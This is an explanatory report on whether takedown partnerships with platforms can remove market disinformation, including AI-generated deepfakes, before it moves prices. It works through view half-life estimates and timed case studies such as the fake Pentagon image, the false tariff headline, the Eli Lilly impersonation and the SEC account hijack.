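# Can Rapid Takedown Partnerships Contain AI-Generated Market Disinformation in Time?

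## What takedown partnerships do and what "in time" means

A takedown partnership is a standing arrangement, voluntary or set in law, in which a platform reviews reports from a named body, such as a central bank, a charity or a police unit, before those from ordinary users. When the body finds a fake post, it sends the platform a notice that identifies the specific item as illegal or against the platform's rules. If the platform's reviewers agree, a takedown follows, in which the service that hosts the post, ad, account or website removes it.

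Market disinformation is deliberately false information that can move the price of an asset or lead people to invest or withdraw money. An honest error with the same effect is a false report. Generative AI now lets someone with no editing skill produce a convincing deepfake. A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video that shows a real person or event falsely, such as a chief executive resigning on camera or smoke over a refinery.

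Whether takedown partnerships can contain AI-generated market disinformation depends mostly on timing. A falsehood does most of its damage in a limited period, its harm window, and a removal helps only if it comes before that window closes. Removal four hours after notice would be quick for a fraudulent ad that would otherwise stay up all summer, but it would not help people who lost money on a forged merger announcement that traders acted on within four minutes.

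### Forms of market disinformation, from fast to slow

The fastest kind of market disinformation is the price hoax, false news that makes traders buy or sell at once. A takedown may have only minutes to work, because trading programs act on headlines faster than people can check them. The price may recover as soon as someone denies the story, but anyone who sold at the bottom will still have sold at the low price.

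An impostor can make announcements in a company's name through a fake or hijacked account or a forged press release. The damage continues until the real company issues a denial, which may take minutes or most of a day. A false rumour that a bank is failing causes harm over hours or days by prompting withdrawals. Enough withdrawals can make the rumour true, and removing the posts is then too late to help.

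Share-pumping takes days or weeks. Promoters buy a thinly traded share, talk it up with false claims, often in closed chat groups, and sell to the people they have persuaded. Investment-scam ads are the slowest. These paid advertisements lead to fake trading sites, often using a deepfake of a celebrity or politician as bait. Victims lose money on different days, so removing an ad after three weeks is late but still prevents further losses.

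### Four kinds of partnership

Many platforms run their own priority programmes. YouTube's Priority Flagger programme gives government agencies and non-governmental organisations a web form, and moderators review their flags first. The moderators apply the same standards as they do to other flags, and nothing is removed automatically. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which probably makes it harder for outsiders to learn how fast the programme works. The programme covers violations of YouTube's rules but not of national law. Google, which owns YouTube, also separates the two across its services. Invited partners report policy violations worldwide, while a separate programme takes reports of illegal content from bodies approved by EU authorities. A market falsehood may break a platform's rules but not the law, or the reverse, so a flagger who picks the wrong form can lose time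 before anyone reviews the post.

In a regulator's voluntary request channel, the regulator's staff search for unlawful financial promotions and ask the platform to take them down. Because the request is not an order, its force comes from the regulator's standing and from whatever else the regulator could do if the platform ignored it. Governments run few voluntary flagging schemes. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that a study for the European Commission counted 47, of which platforms administer 31, civil society groups 12 and governmental organisations four. The schemes most often deal with intellectual property, online violence and the protection of minors.

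The statutory version of these partnerships is the trusted flagger, a body officially approved under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) whose notices platforms must handle with priority. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists the Central Bank of Ireland as a trusted flagger for scams and fraud. Platforms still decide for themselves what to remove.

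Finally, some banks and regulators pay contractors to find impostor websites and get them taken offline. The contractor writes to the firm that hosts the site or to the registrar that sold its domain name. The post that links to the site stays up. Removing the site can be enough to stop an investment scam, because the ad no longer leads to a page where victims can hand over money. But a price hoax often has no website behind it, so this kind of contractor has nothing to remove.

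All of these arrangements, at most, move a partner's reports closer to the front of the review queue. *Safety at Stake* (2023), by Internews, a non-profit that supports news media, examined response times in Meta's priority programme. According to Computing's *Meta Trusted Partner Program failing to fulfil core remit*, it found that some of the programme's 465 member groups waited as long as ordinary users do, and that in some cases Meta did not respond at all. Those groups were reporting death threats and incitement, which are easier to recognise than a false claim about a company's accounts.

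### From publication to the last copy

Several delays separate a post's publication from its disappearance, and priority handling shortens only some of them.

The clock starts when the item is published. A platform's filter, the company concerned or a regulator's monitoring team then has to detect the item and work out that it is false. Working out that it is false can take longer than detecting it, because a novel AI image may have no original to compare it with. Next, somebody has to write a notice with the exact link and a reason, and overnight there may be nobody on duty to do it. The platform then decides whether to act, checking the item against its own rules and sometimes against national law. A moderator will probably struggle to judge quickly whether two companies are really in merger talks.

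Removing an item takes seconds, but the removal may be partial. If the item breaks the law in only one country, the platform can block it there and leave it visible to traders everywhere else. Screenshots, re-uploads and posts on rival platforms each have to be detected and reported separately, so the delay starts again with each copy.

Suppose someone posts a forged profit warning at 10:00. A regulator's team spots it at 10:40 and sends the platform a notice at 11:00. At 11:30 the platform agrees and removes the post. The notice-to-action time, from the notice to the platform's decision, is 30 minutes. The time online, from publication to removal, is 90 minutes. Investors could see the post for all 90 minutes, but platforms mostly publish notice-to-action times.

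Article 15 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires hosting services to report how many notices they receive and the median time they need to act on them. They must report at least once a year, and very large platforms twice, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Meta's figures for its partner programme, described in *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel*, also measure time from receipt, in this case until the final response. Meta counts this time in days, which is no use for judging a response to a price hoax, and also reports the share of cases it resolves within five days.

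The two measures can differ widely. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) note that most platforms report a median takedown time of under 24 hours after notification, while the platforms' own records of individual removals show illegal content staying up for weeks or months. They infer that much of the delay comes before anyone detects or flags the item. The comparison is rough because the medians cover notices of every kind, whereas the removal records cover only content that platforms label illegal, which is under 1% of what they moderate. Those records also omit the date of the notice. Still, it is hard to see what besides late detection or flagging could explain so large a difference.

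All these numbers come from the platforms. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first reports in the EU's common format, for the second half of 2025, and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight platforms they examined. X took a median of 30.9 days to file the record of a decision in the EU's database. That delay is in filing, not removal, but it weakens confidence in the timestamps.

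### How much a removal prevents

A simple calculation connects time online to harm. Suppose that the rate at which people view a post halves every *h* hours. Then removal after *T* hours prevents this share of its views:

2^(−T/h)

At time *T* the rate has fallen to 2^(−T/h) of its starting value. The rest of the curve is a scaled-down copy of the whole, so the views still to come are the same fraction of the full total. Views here are impressions, which count each time someone sees an item. Reach counts the people who see it, so it is smaller than impressions when the same person sees a post twice.

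Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) provide a good measurement of *h* for a fast platform in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*. Within weeks of Twitter starting to show view counts in December 2022, they had tracked about 5,000 tweets, reading each one's count a thousand times over eleven hours and once more after a day. The median tweet collected half of its 24-hour views in 79.5 minutes. The mean was 131.6 minutes because a minority of tweets took much longer. In a larger sample, views per second peaked an average of 72 seconds after posting.

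If *h* is 80 minutes, removing a post after 30 minutes prevents about 77% of its views, after three hours about 21%, and after a day almost none. The forged profit warning was online for 90 minutes, so removing it prevented 46% of its views, not the 77% implied by the published figure of 30 minutes. A partnership that cut the platform's decision time to zero would have raised this only to 59%, because detecting the post and writing the notice took the first hour. To prevent more, the partner has to detect such posts sooner.

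New views fall roughly in proportion to one over the post's age, which is faster at first and slower later than the exponential formula assumes. The median tweet's view count grew 3.75-fold between its twentieth minute and the end of the first day, so it had about 27% of its first-day views at twenty minutes, compared with 16% under the formula. About a third of tweets gained more than 10% in further views between the first day and the third. The formula therefore somewhat overstates the effect of very early removals and somewhat understates that of very late ones.

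A bigger worry is that Pfeffer and colleagues sampled ordinary tweets, AI-made or not, and the median one had seven views after half an hour, far fewer than a hoax that moves a market would get. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, followed 237,677 posts on X for which volunteers had proposed a fact-check. These posts took on average about six hours to collect half of the reposts they would get in 36 hours. Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025) describes a study of 2.6 million Facebook posts by news and entertainment pages, in which the median time to half of all engagement (likes, shares and comments) was three hours. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025) reports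 that most views on Weibo, a Chinese platform, come within four hours of posting. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, cite a compilation that gives a much shorter figure for Twitter, 24 minutes, and 8.8 days for YouTube.

The half-lives in the table come from different measures (views, reposts, engagement), so the rows are only loosely comparable. Each percentage is the share of that activity that a removal prevents under the formula.

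| Half-life | Source | After 30 minutes | After 3 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes (Twitter) | Schneider and Rizoiu | 42% | under 1% | about 0% |
| 80 minutes (Twitter) | Pfeffer and colleagues | 77% | 21% | about 0% |
| 3 hours (Facebook) | Northeastern University | 89% | 50% | under 1% |
| 6 hours (fact-checked posts on X) | Chuai and colleagues | 94% | 71% | 6% |
| 8.8 days (YouTube) | Schneider and Rizoiu | over 99% | 99% | 92% |

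Facebook's removals have done poorly by this standard. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the three-hour figure, uses a trained model to predict how much more engagement a post would have received, and estimates that removals prevented only 24–30% of it. Most of the removed posts were spam, and the study did not examine whether a partner had flagged them. Facebook was also slow after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. It began to clear out older posts nearly a week later, and *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) found that these removals disrupted less than 1% of predicted future engagement.

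Late removal can still help, because it stops people seeing the post and also prevents some of the posts it would have provoked. Schneider and Rizoiu model this much as epidemiologists model infection. If each harmful post directly provokes *n* more, with *n* below 1, the cascade totals 1/(1 − *n*) posts. They put *n* at 0.75 for tweets with the hashtag #climatescam, which gives a cascade of four posts. By their formulas, about 86% of direct reactions have happened by 24 hours, yet removal at that point shrinks the cascade to about 2.8 posts, a cut of 29%. For #americafirst, with *n* at 0.44, the cut is 13%. The model assumes that the platform also removes every harmful descendant 24 hours after it appears, which is generous. The gain also applies to arguments that people keep up for weeks, a pattern that fits share-pumping but not a price hoax.

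Even the most favourable row of the table is misleading for a price hoax, because prices can move before most views occur. With a half-life of 80 minutes, a post has had only about 4% of its views after five minutes. If the traders who move the price were among those early viewers, removing the post at that point would prevent the remaining 96% of views but not the fall in price.

Investment-scam ads depart from the formula in the other direction. Their views don't decay because the advertiser buys them, so an ad that would have run evenly for 60 days has yet to reach 92% of its audience on day five.

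## The fake Pentagon image and the false tariff headline

False news on social media moved share prices well before generative AI. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause'* (Jones, 2025) reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by almost 150 points, or about 1%. *When fake news meets oil markets* (Hilotin) puts the loss at more than $100 billion within minutes and adds that prices recovered once traders learned the report was false.

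The hackers used a trusted name and no picture. Their hoax was very easy to refute because the agency knew at once that it had not written the post, but the correction still came after the market had fallen.

Two later episodes are documented well enough to follow minute by minute and to estimate what a perfect takedown partnership could have saved. In a perfect partnership, a partner sends a notice the moment anyone could know the claim is false, and the platform removes every copy within the same minute. All times are US Eastern.

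### The Pentagon image, 22 May 2023

Nobody has established who made the picture of black smoke beside an official-looking building. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023), it first appeared on a Facebook account that also posted about the QAnon conspiracy theory. The evidence that AI generated the picture is mostly visual flaws. Nick Waters, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, pointed out that the fence merged into the crowd barriers.

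*A tweet about a Pentagon explosion was fake. It still went viral*, a Washington Post story reprinted in The Day, gives the fullest timeline. At 10:06 an anonymous Twitter account called Walter Bloomberg, which had more than 650,000 followers and has no connection to Bloomberg News, posted an "initial report" of a large explosion near the Pentagon, without a picture. A second market-news account, with 386,000 followers, posted the same claim in the same minute, and a third followed at 10:08. At 10:11, five minutes after Walter Bloomberg's post, an account named Bloomberg Feed posted the claim with the image. It had fewer than 1,000 followers but also a blue tick, which Twitter had recently begun to sell by subscription. The Russian state broadcaster RT and the financial site ZeroHedge then carried the story to much larger audiences.

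The Dow dropped 85 points within four minutes and recovered about as fast. The S&P 500 fell roughly 0.3%. Jamaica Observer's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market* reports that Treasury bonds and gold briefly rose. Investors buy both when they are frightened. A 0.3% move is ordinary, and *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a paper on synthetic images, says only that the dip coincided with the false report. But the bond and gold moves make it likely that the report caused the dip.

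A tweet reproduced by WSB-TV (2023) claimed a $500 billion market swing. A 0.3% fall in an index then worth roughly $35 trillion is about $100 billion, so the claim is probably several times too high.

It is less clear that the image caused the drop. Snopes cites a report that the S&P 500 was down 0.26% four minutes after one prominent user tweeted the false news. If that user was Walter Bloomberg, the low came at about 10:10, a minute before Bloomberg Feed posted the picture. The picture was already on Facebook and may have started the rumour, but many of the people who sold had probably read only a line of text. Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Washington Post that anyone with Photoshop experience could have made the image, and probably a better one. DiResta thought the failure was in the signals that help people judge whether breaking news is trustworthy.

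The dip was also only a quarter the size of the 2013 dip in percentage terms. A post without a picture from a real news agency's hijacked account moved the market more than an AI image from accounts imitating a news agency.

Nate Hiner, a captain who handles emergency communications for the Arlington County fire department, was the person best placed to refute the story. He was in a meeting when the first call came at 10:10. He noticed that the department's software had sent no alert, checked the list of active emergency calls and found nothing near the Pentagon, then looked on Twitter for eyewitnesses and found only the picture. These checks took about five minutes. He then contacted spokesmen at the Department of Defense and the Pentagon's police force. Agreeing on a denial and posting it on the fire department's account took about twelve more minutes, until 10:27.

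Other corrections had begun by then. At 10:17 the Walter Bloomberg account reported that the account behind the story had deleted its tweet, and at 10:24 it relayed a denial from a Pentagon spokesperson. Twitter suspended Bloomberg Feed that morning. Facebook labelled the original post false and blocked access to it. RT also deleted its tweet, within minutes according to Snopes but hours later according to Gizmodo.

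A perfect partnership would have had Hiner's finding at about 10:15, nine minutes after the first big posts. By the half-life formula, removing the posts then would have prevented more than 90% of a typical tweet's views, but almost none of the market's fall. If the fall began at 10:06, the Dow had already dropped and fully or almost fully recovered by 10:15. To stop the selling, the platform would have had to act by about 10:07, three minutes before anyone called the fire department.

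Hiner would also have been an unlikely partner, because a takedown partnership for market disinformation would normally run through a securities regulator. The regulator's staff would have had to call the fire department to find out whether the smoke in Arlington was real. The Pentagon's own police force had no verification badge on Twitter, so its denial looked less official than the hoax.

On this timing, the recovery also came before the official denials. Traders seem to have reversed course when no second picture, eyewitness or news agency backed up the story. The denials spread far less widely than the claim. The Pentagon police's repost of the denial had 78,000 views by 4 p.m., while Walter Bloomberg's false tweet had passed 730,000 by 1:50 p.m. That gap hardly mattered for the price, because a fairly small number of well-informed traders can push an index back to its earlier level.

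A manipulator who had bet on a fall in advance would still have had plenty of time to take a profit, as Hetzner (2023) notes in *Pentagon attack hoax that triggered brief market selloff illustrates pitfalls*, though nobody has shown that anyone did. Investors were already nervous that week about a possible US government default, which may have made them quicker to sell.

### The tariff headline, 7 April 2025

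The second episode was far larger, and AI is not known to have played a part in it. On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced tariffs on nearly all US trading partners, and share prices fell for days. On 6 April Bill Ackman, a hedge fund manager who had backed Trump, publicly called for a 90-day "time out". At about 8:30 the next morning a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider one. Hassett replied that "the president is going to decide what the president is going to decide."

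About an hour and a half later, a headline had turned that non-answer into a statement by Hassett that Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. The table combines four chronologies: Czopek (2025), *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*, from the fact-checking site PolitiFact; an NPR report carried by the Boston public broadcaster GBH; The Insider's *U.S. stock market soars, then crashes within 30 minutes*; and Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

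| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10:08 | The S&P 500 starts a rise that adds about $2.4 trillion by 10:18 | GBH |
| 10:09 | Trading desks circulate the headline, according to the account that first posted it on X | Czopek |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with about 700 followers, posts it | Czopek |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, now with about 850,000 followers, repeats it | Czopek |
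| 10:14 | The market news site ForexLive warns that the source is unclear | Czopek |
| 10:15 | An anchor on the business channel CNBC reads it out | Wealth Professional |
| 10:17 | The main indices start to fall | The Insider |
| 10:18 | CNBC shows the headline in an on-screen banner | Wealth Professional |
| 10:20 | The news agency Reuters publishes it, citing CNBC | Wealth Professional |
| 10:27 | Walter Bloomberg deletes its post at about this time | The Insider |
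| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House calls the story "fake news" | Czopek |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X denies it | Czopek |
| 12:28 p.m. | Reuters replaces its story with a withdrawal notice | The Insider |

By 10:41 the $2.4 trillion was gone.

Walter Bloomberg's post usually gets the blame, but prices had been rising for about five minutes when it appeared. The account's owner told the Wall Street Journal that they had first seen the headline at 10:09, then found it in another account's post at 10:12, and thought it credible "given the market movement". CNBC's anchors then looked for a reason for the same rally and found the headline, and an employee put it in the banner, wrongly believing that someone had confirmed it. Reuters relied on CNBC. When people later asked the two X accounts for their source, both cited CNBC or Reuters, which had carried the story after they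 did.

The tariff headline most likely came from a misreading of the Hassett interview, although Hammer Capital has never said which trading desks it was quoting. On that evidence, it was a false report rather than market disinformation, but The Insider does not rule out that somebody planned it.

If the $2.4 trillion rise was spread evenly, at $240 billion a minute, a partnership that removed every copy on X from 10:11 could have prevented at most about $1.7 trillion of it. Removal from 10:13 could have prevented at most about $1.2 trillion. Both figures are probably far too high, because they assume that the posts on X were driving the purchases. If trading desks were already passing the headline round at 10:09, it was spreading through private messages that no platform's moderators would see.

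They also assume that someone knew by 10:11 that the headline was false. A clip of the interview had been publicly available on X since 8:33, but it showed only that Hassett had not made the statement there. Only the White House could rule out the rest of the headline, and its first known denial came at 10:33, a quarter of an hour after the peak, so a notice sent then could not have prevented any of the rise.

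A moderator also could not have determined whether the headline was true by judging how plausible the policy was. On 9 April Trump announced a 90-day delay to some tariffs for all countries except China, almost exactly as the false headline had described.

News coverage mostly credits the White House with ending the rally. Jones writes that its denial made the gains evaporate, and *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (Roberts, 2025) puts the denial an hour after the first tweet and the deletion after that. More exact chronologies don't support this order, since they show prices turning at about 10:17, ten minutes before Walter Bloomberg deleted its post and sixteen before CNBC reported the denial. CNBC's banner and the Reuters story, which should have kept the rally going, appeared when it was already reversing.

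Doubt about the headline better explains the market's reversal. Specialist sites were quick to doubt it. ForexLive had questioned it by 10:14, and investingLive's *The Hassett comment that turned around markets likely didn't happen* (2025) called it probable fake news and noted that the X account citing CNBC had posted before CNBC did. A CNBC host also said on air that the programme would try to trace it. The official denial probably completed the fall and kept the rally from restarting. The deletion of the post may have added to the doubt, but by then the post had an estimated 1.2 million views.

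Someone who held shares from 10:00 to 11:00 ended up roughly where they began, so the $2.4 trillion doesn't measure what investors lost. People who bought near the top lost money, and those who sold to them gained. According to Roberts, the S&P 500 climbed over 7% and then gave up nearly all of that gain. If it had given up the whole gain, someone who invested $10,000 at the peak would have been down about $650. By the same reckoning, someone who sold $10,000 of shares at the bottom of the Pentagon dip missed out on about $30.

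### Why trading halts did not help

Stock exchanges stop trading when prices move too far, too fast, even if no one knows whether the news is true. The United States has two automatic versions of this halt, and both took their present form in April 2013, the month of the Associated Press hack.

A market-wide halt stops all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

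The halt for single shares is called limit up-limit down. Each share has a price band that extends 5% either side of its average price over the previous five minutes for most large companies, and 10% for most smaller ones. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Exchanges can also halt trading in a share manually while its company prepares an announcement.

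The Pentagon dip was far below both thresholds. A market-wide halt at 0.3% would stop trading on most days, usually for no reason. On 7 April 2025 the false headline pushed prices up, and only falls trigger the market-wide halt. The drop that followed did not trigger it either, because the rule measures from the previous close, not from the peak. The Dow went from 800 points above Friday's close to 629 below it, a fall of less than 2% by the rule's measure.

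The single-share rule applies to rises as well as falls, but most of the rally didn't trigger it because the rule compares a share's price with its five-minute average. When a price climbs steadily, that average trails it by about two and a half minutes of movement. A share that rose 7% in ten minutes would therefore have been less than 2% above its average, inside the 5% band. It would have had to climb about 2% a minute to reach the edge. Some volatile shares may have done that, but a typical one would have kept trading throughout.

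When a pause triggers, it can still give people useful time to check a report. Hiner needed five minutes to find out that nothing had happened at the Pentagon, which is as long as a single-share pause lasts. The denial was published seventeen minutes after the first call, slightly longer than a market-wide halt. But a halt also stops people from trading on news that turns out to be true.

### A post deleted in ten minutes, and an AI video, in 2026

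The best-documented case from 2026 comes close to a real-world test of very fast removal. On 10 March, during the war between the United States and Iran, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, posted on X that the Navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. No escort had taken place, making this another false report with no sign of AI. The post stayed up for about ten minutes, according to a news report republished by Newswav. An Energy Department spokesperson told AFP, in a report carried by Al-Monitor (2026), that staff had put the wrong caption on a video clip.

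Removal came ten minutes after publication, which is probably faster than any partnership would manage, but oil had already plunged. Roytburg (2026), in *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House*, reports that West Texas Intermediate, the US benchmark crude, fell by as much as 19%, and that one exchange-traded fund tied to oil futures lost $84 million in ten minutes. The share-trading halts did not affect this, since oil trades mainly as futures under separate exchange rules.

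The 19% fall overstates the post's effect. Oil had already come down from $119 a barrel the day before, after Trump called the war almost complete, and Bloomberg's *US Didn't Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026) describes prices as extending declines when the post appeared. World Oil's *Oil drops 12% as uncertainty surrounds Strait of Hormuz tanker traffic* (2026) reports that the price settled 12% down at just above $83. Those figures imply a low of around $77, so oil recovered about a third of the day's fall. It is impossible to say how much of the remaining fall Wright's post caused, because officials were sending conflicting signals all day.

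Removal did seem to help here. A live note by investingLive (2026) shows oil below $80, then rebounding when Wright deleted the post. The price probably rebounded because traders can take it as a retraction when a cabinet secretary withdraws a claim about his own government. If X had removed the post, they would have had to guess whether the claim was false, the account had been hacked, or someone in government wanted a true statement kept quiet. Oil analyst Andy Lipow told Fortune that even the quick deletion left people wondering what was going on.

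It is also hard to see who could have sent X a notice. A financial regulator cannot check where the Navy's ships are, and a platform would be reckless to delete a minister's statement about military operations on the word of an outside group. Only the government could have flagged the post with authority, and it could delete the post itself more quickly.

The 2026 case that did involve AI had no measurable effect. At the end of August, Trump posted videos of explosions engulfing Kharg Island, the terminal for about 90% of Iran's oil exports, and said it was being blown "to smithereens". The videos were AI-generated and nobody had attacked the island, as Al-Monitor reported at the time. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose above $90 that day. But Fortune (2026) describes real strikes in the same 24 hours, including a US attack on rocket launchers on another Iranian island and an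 Iranian attack on American bases in Jordan, and those alone could explain the rise.

Traders may also have learned to ignore the source. Ten days earlier, Davis and Geman (2026), in *Why oil markets are ignoring Trump's "truths"*, compared Brent's average price in the five minutes before and after each of Trump's posts about Iran and found that the changes had been shrinking. Ignoring the account gives some protection against fakes posted from it, but also slows traders' response when one of its posts is true.

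### Denials and when they come

Someone has to know that a claim is false before they can report it to a platform or deny it publicly. A denial then goes straight to traders and newswires, while a notice goes to a moderator who has to be persuaded, and traders don't learn what is true from the removal that follows. Removal therefore adds little against a price hoax unless it can happen before the facts are known. A platform can sometimes act that early when an account breaks a rule unrelated to the claim, for instance by posing as a news service, as Bloomberg Feed did.

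Denials can work very fast when the company has a plain answer to give. On 13 April 2026 the technology website SemiAccurate reported that the chip maker Nvidia had been negotiating for more than a year to buy a large company in a deal that would reshape the PC market. Shares in the PC makers Dell and HP rallied, and Dell closed at a record $189.79. An Nvidia spokesperson then told Bloomberg News that the company was not in talks to acquire any PC maker. Both stocks fell more than 3% in after-hours trading, erasing much of the day's gains, according to Capital Brief's *Nvidia denies talks to acquire PC maker*. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Denies Acquisition Rumor That Sparked Dell, HP Rise* (2026) is time-stamped 4:19 p.m., nineteen minutes after the market closed.

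Nvidia was responsible for most of the delay in that case. The rally lasted through the trading session, and anyone who bought Dell near the close paid the top price. No takedown partnership would have shortened the delay, because the claim was on a news website, SemiAccurate, which presented it as reporting. Nobody has shown that it was a hoax.

Many companies routinely answer takeover rumours with "no comment", partly because a denial that turns out to be misleading can itself break US securities law. The pizza chain Papa Johns faced this problem in November 2025, when obscure websites published a false report that the investment firm TriArtisan had offered $65 a share for it. Hunterbrook Media's *$PZZA Gate* traces the earliest version it could find to about an hour before the US market opened. ABC Money, a site unrelated to the broadcaster ABC, then spread the report, and the financial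 outlets Barron's and Seeking Alpha both cited that site. The shares rose more than 18%.

Papa Johns and TriArtisan both declined to comment to Barron's. The only denials came from anonymous people described as familiar with the matter. Hunterbrook's account needs some caution because its affiliated investment fund had bet on a fall in the share price and stood to gain from debunking the story. But Bloomberg News also found a source who said there had been no discussions. By then, more than 120 websites had copies of a second version of the story from a gardening blog. ABC Money's article had disappeared by the next morning, after a full day of trading.

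## Fake and hijacked accounts: Eli Lilly and the SEC

A company may have legal reasons to stay silent about a takeover rumour, as Papa Johns did, but it has far less reason to when someone publishes a false announcement in its name. It knows at once that the announcement is false, and it can go straight to the platform without waiting for a regulator to notice. Removal should therefore have its best chance of outpacing a fast-moving falsehood in these cases, if it ever can.

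Two US cases came close to these conditions. In November 2022 a fake Twitter account posed as the drug maker Eli Lilly. In January 2024 an intruder took over the real X account of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets. Neither case is known to have involved AI. Both fake posts were a few lines of text that anyone could have typed, so the response times probably apply to AI-written posts too. They are less useful for estimating response times to deepfake ads that use executives' faces, which can run for weeks.

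### Free insulin, 10 November 2022

For years Twitter had put a blue tick on accounts whose identity it had confirmed. In November 2022 its new owner, Elon Musk, began selling the tick to anyone for $8 a month. The new tick looked the same as the old one, but Twitter no longer checked who was buying it.

One buyer was Sean, a writer at the labour advocacy outlet More Perfect Union. In the outlet's *Revealed*, Sean describes renaming an old parody account, made for Mothman's fictional Senate campaign, after Eli Lilly to protest against insulin prices. The change took ten minutes. According to 340B Report's *Fake Lilly Twitter Account Tweets "Insulin Is Free Now"*, the account posted at 1:36 p.m. Eastern time, "We are excited to announce insulin is free now."

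A Washington Post report, republished by the Press Herald, gives the fullest account of Lilly's response. Lilly officials rushed to reach their contacts at Twitter and demanded that they remove the tweet. Musk had laid off about half of Twitter's staff six days earlier, and Twitter did not react for hours. Lilly then apologised from its real account for the "misleading" message. TheBlaze's copy of the apology is timestamped 4:09 p.m., so Lilly first called Twitter some time in the two and a half hours before that.

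The calls did not get the fake account suspended that afternoon. Five hours later it was still active, and one of Twitter's advertising sales representatives publicly begged Musk to remove it. The tweet stayed up for more than six hours, drew millions of views and inspired copycats, including one that put the price of Humalog, Lilly's insulin, at $400. Twitter suspended the original account late that night.

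Under the half-life formula, removing an ordinary tweet after six hours prevents about 4% of its views. With the six-hour half-life that Chuai and colleagues found for fact-checked posts, removal would have prevented half of the views. The second figure is probably closer for a tweet that people were still sharing that evening.

The order of events also suggests that asking for a takedown delayed Lilly's correction. Lilly seems to have tried to get the tweet removed first and to have published a correction only when that failed, although it controlled its real account throughout and could have denied the claim within minutes.

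### Did the tweet move Lilly's shares?

Many people blamed the hoax for a fall in Eli Lilly's share price, and one tweet saying it had cost the company "billions" got more than 380,000 likes. The shares did fall 4% on Friday, the day after the hoax, a loss of about $13 billion for a company worth about $330 billion.

The timing makes it hard to blame the tweet for the fall in Lilly's stock. The market was open for nearly two and a half hours after the fake appeared, ample time for traders to react to a drug maker giving away a major product. When trading resumed on Friday morning, Lilly's denial had been public for more than 17 hours. 340B Report puts the fall within 20 minutes of the tweet, but the Press Herald and *A fake Eli Lilly tweet drove its stock down* (Mendoza, 2022) date it to Friday.

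Despite that headline, Mendoza calls the cause unclear and gives the strongest evidence against blaming the tweet. Lilly fell by more than 5% at one stage on Friday. Novo Nordisk, the Danish insulin maker, fell about 5.1%, and Sanofi of France, which also makes insulin, fell about 4.5%, though nobody had impersonated either company with a promise of free insulin. Lilly's fall was within a percentage point of both, well within the ordinary variation between three shares on one day.

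The tweet may still have hurt all three companies by reviving public anger about insulin prices. Senator Bernie Sanders used it to attack Lilly's pricing, and one scientist told Mendoza that the market might have realised how angry people were. But the Press Herald describes Lilly's fall as in line with other health care shares, presumably including many that have nothing to do with insulin. And if investors were reacting to genuine anger over insulin prices, removing the tweet would not have changed much.

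The tweet therefore probably had little or no effect on the share price. Lilly feared harm to its reputation and to patients, who routinely asked its accounts medical questions. Twitter may have lost more than Lilly. On Friday morning Lilly halted all its advertising on Twitter, which by then had paused sales of the tick and begun adding "official" labels to large companies' accounts.

### The SEC's account, 9 January 2024

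Early in 2024 investors expected the SEC to approve the first US exchange-traded funds that hold Bitcoin directly. Such a fund's shares trade like any company's, so people could invest in Bitcoin through an ordinary brokerage account. The timeline that the SEC (2024) published shows how an intruder exploited the wait:

- **Shortly after 4:00 p.m.:** The intruder gains control of the SEC's account on X.
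- **4:11 p.m.:** The account announces that the SEC has approved the funds.
- **4:13 p.m., approximately:** A second post, "$BTC", appears. The intruder later deletes it but leaves the first one up.
- **4:26 p.m.:** SEC press staff use the X account of the chairman, Gary Gensler, to say that somebody has compromised the agency's account and that it has approved nothing.
- **4:42 p.m.:** Having deleted the false post, staff publish a correction on the SEC's own account.
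- **4:40 to 5:30 p.m.:** At some point in this period, the intruder loses access.

Bitcoin trades around the clock, so the stock market's 4 p.m. close gave no protection. CoinDesk's *Fake Bitcoin ETF Approval Tweet Causes $90M in Liquidations* (2024) reports that the price immediately jumped from $46,800 to $47,680, then fell to $45,400. Other price feeds show wider swings. The Block's *Bitcoin price spikes and dips following fake SEC spot bitcoin ETF approval* gives a peak of about $47,950 and a low of $45,285, with a partial recovery to $45,881 by 4:38 p.m. Kitco (2024) gives a low of $44,705 within the same hour.

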